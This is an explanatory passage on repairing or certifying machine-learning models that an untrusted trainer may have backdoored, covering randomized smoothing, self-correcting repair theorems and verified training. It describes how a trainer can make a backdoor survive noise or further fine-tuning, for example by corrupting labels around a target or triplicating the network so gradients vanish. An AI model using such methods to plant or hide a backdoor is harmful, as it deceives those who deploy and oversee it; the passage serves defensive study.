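Randomized smoothing does not require a specially built network. It replaces a classifier $f$ with a new classifier $g$, which returns the label that $f$ gives most often when the input contains random noise. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives the standard definition, due to Jeremy Cohen and colleagues:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \Pr[f(x+\eta) = c], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

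The label of $g$ cannot change within a Euclidean distance $R$ of $x$. In the form used by *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certified robustness and security, this radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big).$$

Here $p_1$ is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes, $p_2$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is 0.64 when the bounds are 90% and 10%, and 1.16 when they are 99% and 1%.

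The certificate holds for any $f$, tampered with or not. The noise distributions around two nearby inputs overlap almost completely, so the smoothed classifier $g$ takes its majority vote over $f$'s outputs at nearly the same points. Computing the certificate requires only queries to $f$ because the certificate applies to $g$. A signature check may remain in $f$, but the added noise corrupts the signature, so the check fails.

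The guarantee is probabilistic, and certifying a larger radius takes many more runs of the network. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the customer can conclude with 99.9% confidence that the true share is at least 99.3%, which limits the radius to about $2.5\sigma$. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises only to about $3.8\sigma$. Each certified prediction requires one run per copy.

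Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a version for models that output a number between $-1$ and 1. The smoothed model $\tilde{h}$ returns the average output of $h$ over the noise, and

$$|\tilde{h}(x) - \tilde{h}(y)| \le \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\|, \qquad \mathrm{error}(\tilde{h}) \le \mathrm{error}(h) + 2L\sigma\sqrt{d}.$$

The first inequality needs no assumptions about the model or the data. The second assumes that the inputs are uniformly distributed over some region and that the correct output has Lipschitz constant $L$. More noise gives a stronger guarantee but allows a larger error. A customer can test the smoothed model's accuracy on real data, and so does not have to trust the assumptions behind the second inequality.

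The requirements are prohibitive for large perturbations. If the customer wants a key of length 6.3 to change the average output by no more than 0.5, the first inequality requires $\sigma$ to be about 48. Even with the best possible constant, about 0.8 instead of 3.8, $\sigma$ would have to be about 10, while a typical coordinate of the input has size 1. With 10,000 coordinates, keeping the additional error below 0.1 would then require $L$ to be at most 0.00005. The correct output could therefore change by at most 0.005 over a distance of 100, the length of the whole input.

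Smoothing also works poorly on models that have not learned to handle noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares methods on CIFAR-10, measuring the size of a perturbation as the sum of the absolute changes to all values. Without noisy training pictures, the earlier methods reached a certified accuracy of only 10% to 13% for perturbations of size 0.5, little better than guessing. With noisy training pictures, the best of them reached 69.8% at that size and 29.2% at size 3. Smoothing alone is unlikely to repair a finished model from an outside supplier unless the supplier trained it on noise.

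The 2026 paper's method reaches 86.1% and 81.0% at the same two sizes and computes certificates nearly ten times faster. However, it calculates the effect of noise from a linear approximation of the network around each input. An untrusted trainer could build a network that behaves differently where the approximation is inaccurate, so these certificates depend on the model in a way that sampled votes do not. The perturbations are also small, since changing every value by 8/255 would give a size of 96 by this measure.

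A trainer who knows $\sigma$ can prepare for smoothing. Goldwasser and colleagues note that storing the signature in an error-correcting code would let the backdoor survive the noise, but would require a larger change to the input. The trainer can instead corrupt the labels of all inputs around a chosen target. Average accuracy hardly falls, because the region is tiny, but every vote near the target is wrong. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give this as the reason smoothing is not an effective defence against malicious backdoors.

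### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People often try to repair a delivered model by training it a little further on trusted data. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can prevent this from having any effect by putting three copies of the network side by side and returning the majority label. A small change to a single weight affects at most one copy and cannot change the vote, so every gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves the network unchanged. A customer would probably notice that training changed nothing. A signature check can resist further training less conspicuously, because it stays inactive on ordinary inputs and its weights may then receive no gradient. Choudhary and colleagues also found that further training was an unreliable defence against their backdoors in image classifiers.

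Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use a different method, based on work from the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose that a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $58 + 67$, a user can pick a random number, such as 31, and use the program to compute $58 + 31 = 89$ and $67 - 31 = 36$, then $89 + 36$, which gives 25. All three answers are correct at least 55% of the time, so a majority vote over many random choices is almost always right, even if the user doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

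One definition of secure repair requires that, whatever accurate model the trainer delivers, the repaired model be accurate and behave almost exactly like one drawn from a clean distribution that does not depend on the delivered model. The customer can check the delivered model's accuracy on a few labelled examples. The only security assumption is that the correct labels come, at least approximately, from a known family of functions. Repair must also take fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the customer could discard the old one and retrain.

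One theorem covers functions of $n$ random bits, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of selected bits, such as $x_1x_3$. The theorem requires every nonzero weight in the correct function to have a size of at least $\tau$. The repair then has three steps:

1. An algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin queries the suspect model and lists all the parities that have a large weight in it.
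2. Because the suspect model is accurate, each of its weights differs from the correct one by at most $\tau/3$. Parities in the correct function have a weight of at least $2\tau/3$ in the suspect model, and all others have at most $\tau/3$. A cutoff between these values gives the right list, whatever the trainer did.
3. The customer estimates the weights of the listed parities from fresh labelled examples and discards the suspect model.

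The theorem applies to shallow decision trees, among other functions. For trees whose depth grows like $\log n$, the repair takes polynomial time, while a standard method for learning from random examples takes about $n^{\log n}$ steps. But the suspect model must be extremely accurate. For a tree of depth 6, the nonzero weights can be as small as 1/32, in which case the model can be wrong on at most one input in about 150,000.

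Other theorems repair one prediction at a time. Suppose the correct output is a linear function of $n$ coordinates and inputs are uniformly distributed over a convex region. To find the output at $x^*$, the customer draws two random points on a line with $x^*$, queries the suspect model at both, and extends the straight line through the two outputs to $x^*$. The points are sampled so that each one, taken by itself, is uniformly distributed over the region. The trainer therefore cannot corrupt many of these outputs without reducing the model's overall accuracy, and taking the median of the estimates from many pairs removes the effect of the few that are corrupted.

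This guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses $x^*$ and the trainer has corrupted the whole neighbourhood around it, which is the case where smoothing fails. By contrast, in the game that Christiano and colleagues study, the attacker chooses the task but the trigger is random. The linear repair needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries it makes does not grow with $n$, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of $n$ examples.

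Extending the line magnifies errors. In 1,000 dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. If $x^*$ is at the centre, two random points typically differ in their distance from it by only about 0.1% of the radius, so a small error in the model's outputs at those points can become roughly a thousand times larger at $x^*$. To guarantee an error of at most $\delta$, the theorem requires the suspect model to be accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs. For polynomials of degree $k$, the magnification is of order $(nk^2)^k$, or about 16 million for $n = 1{,}000$ and $k = 2$, ignoring constants.

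No such method can work for every task. If the correct labels have no structure, a model's answers on some inputs contain no information about the others, and repair is about as hard as learning from scratch. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues regard their results as preliminary. Repairing an image classifier this way would require a rule for inferring a photograph's label from those of other, randomly drawn photographs, and none of the theorems provides such a rule.

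Whether a repair also removes natural weaknesses depends on the clean standard. For linear functions, the standard is essentially the correct function, so the method corrects both planted and natural errors. But the definition also allows the standard to be an honestly trained model, and a repaired model could then meet the definition while being just as fragile as that model.

### Verified training and certified randomness

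Some measures protect only against planted backdoors, such as a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data with honestly generated random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove they came from the right distribution, or that several servers generate them jointly.

In a simple joint scheme, each server commits to a secret string of bits before seeing the others'. The servers then reveal their strings and add them bit by bit, without carrying. For example, 0110 and 1011 give 1101. If at least one server chooses its string at random and every server reveals what it committed to, the result is random, and no server can steer it towards a backdoor.

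Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than training itself. The customer must also know which algorithm the trainer should run. That is realistic if the customer is only renting computing power, but Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how to verify a trainer hired for expertise.

Even perfect verification leaves natural vulnerability untouched, because honest training produces fragile networks too.
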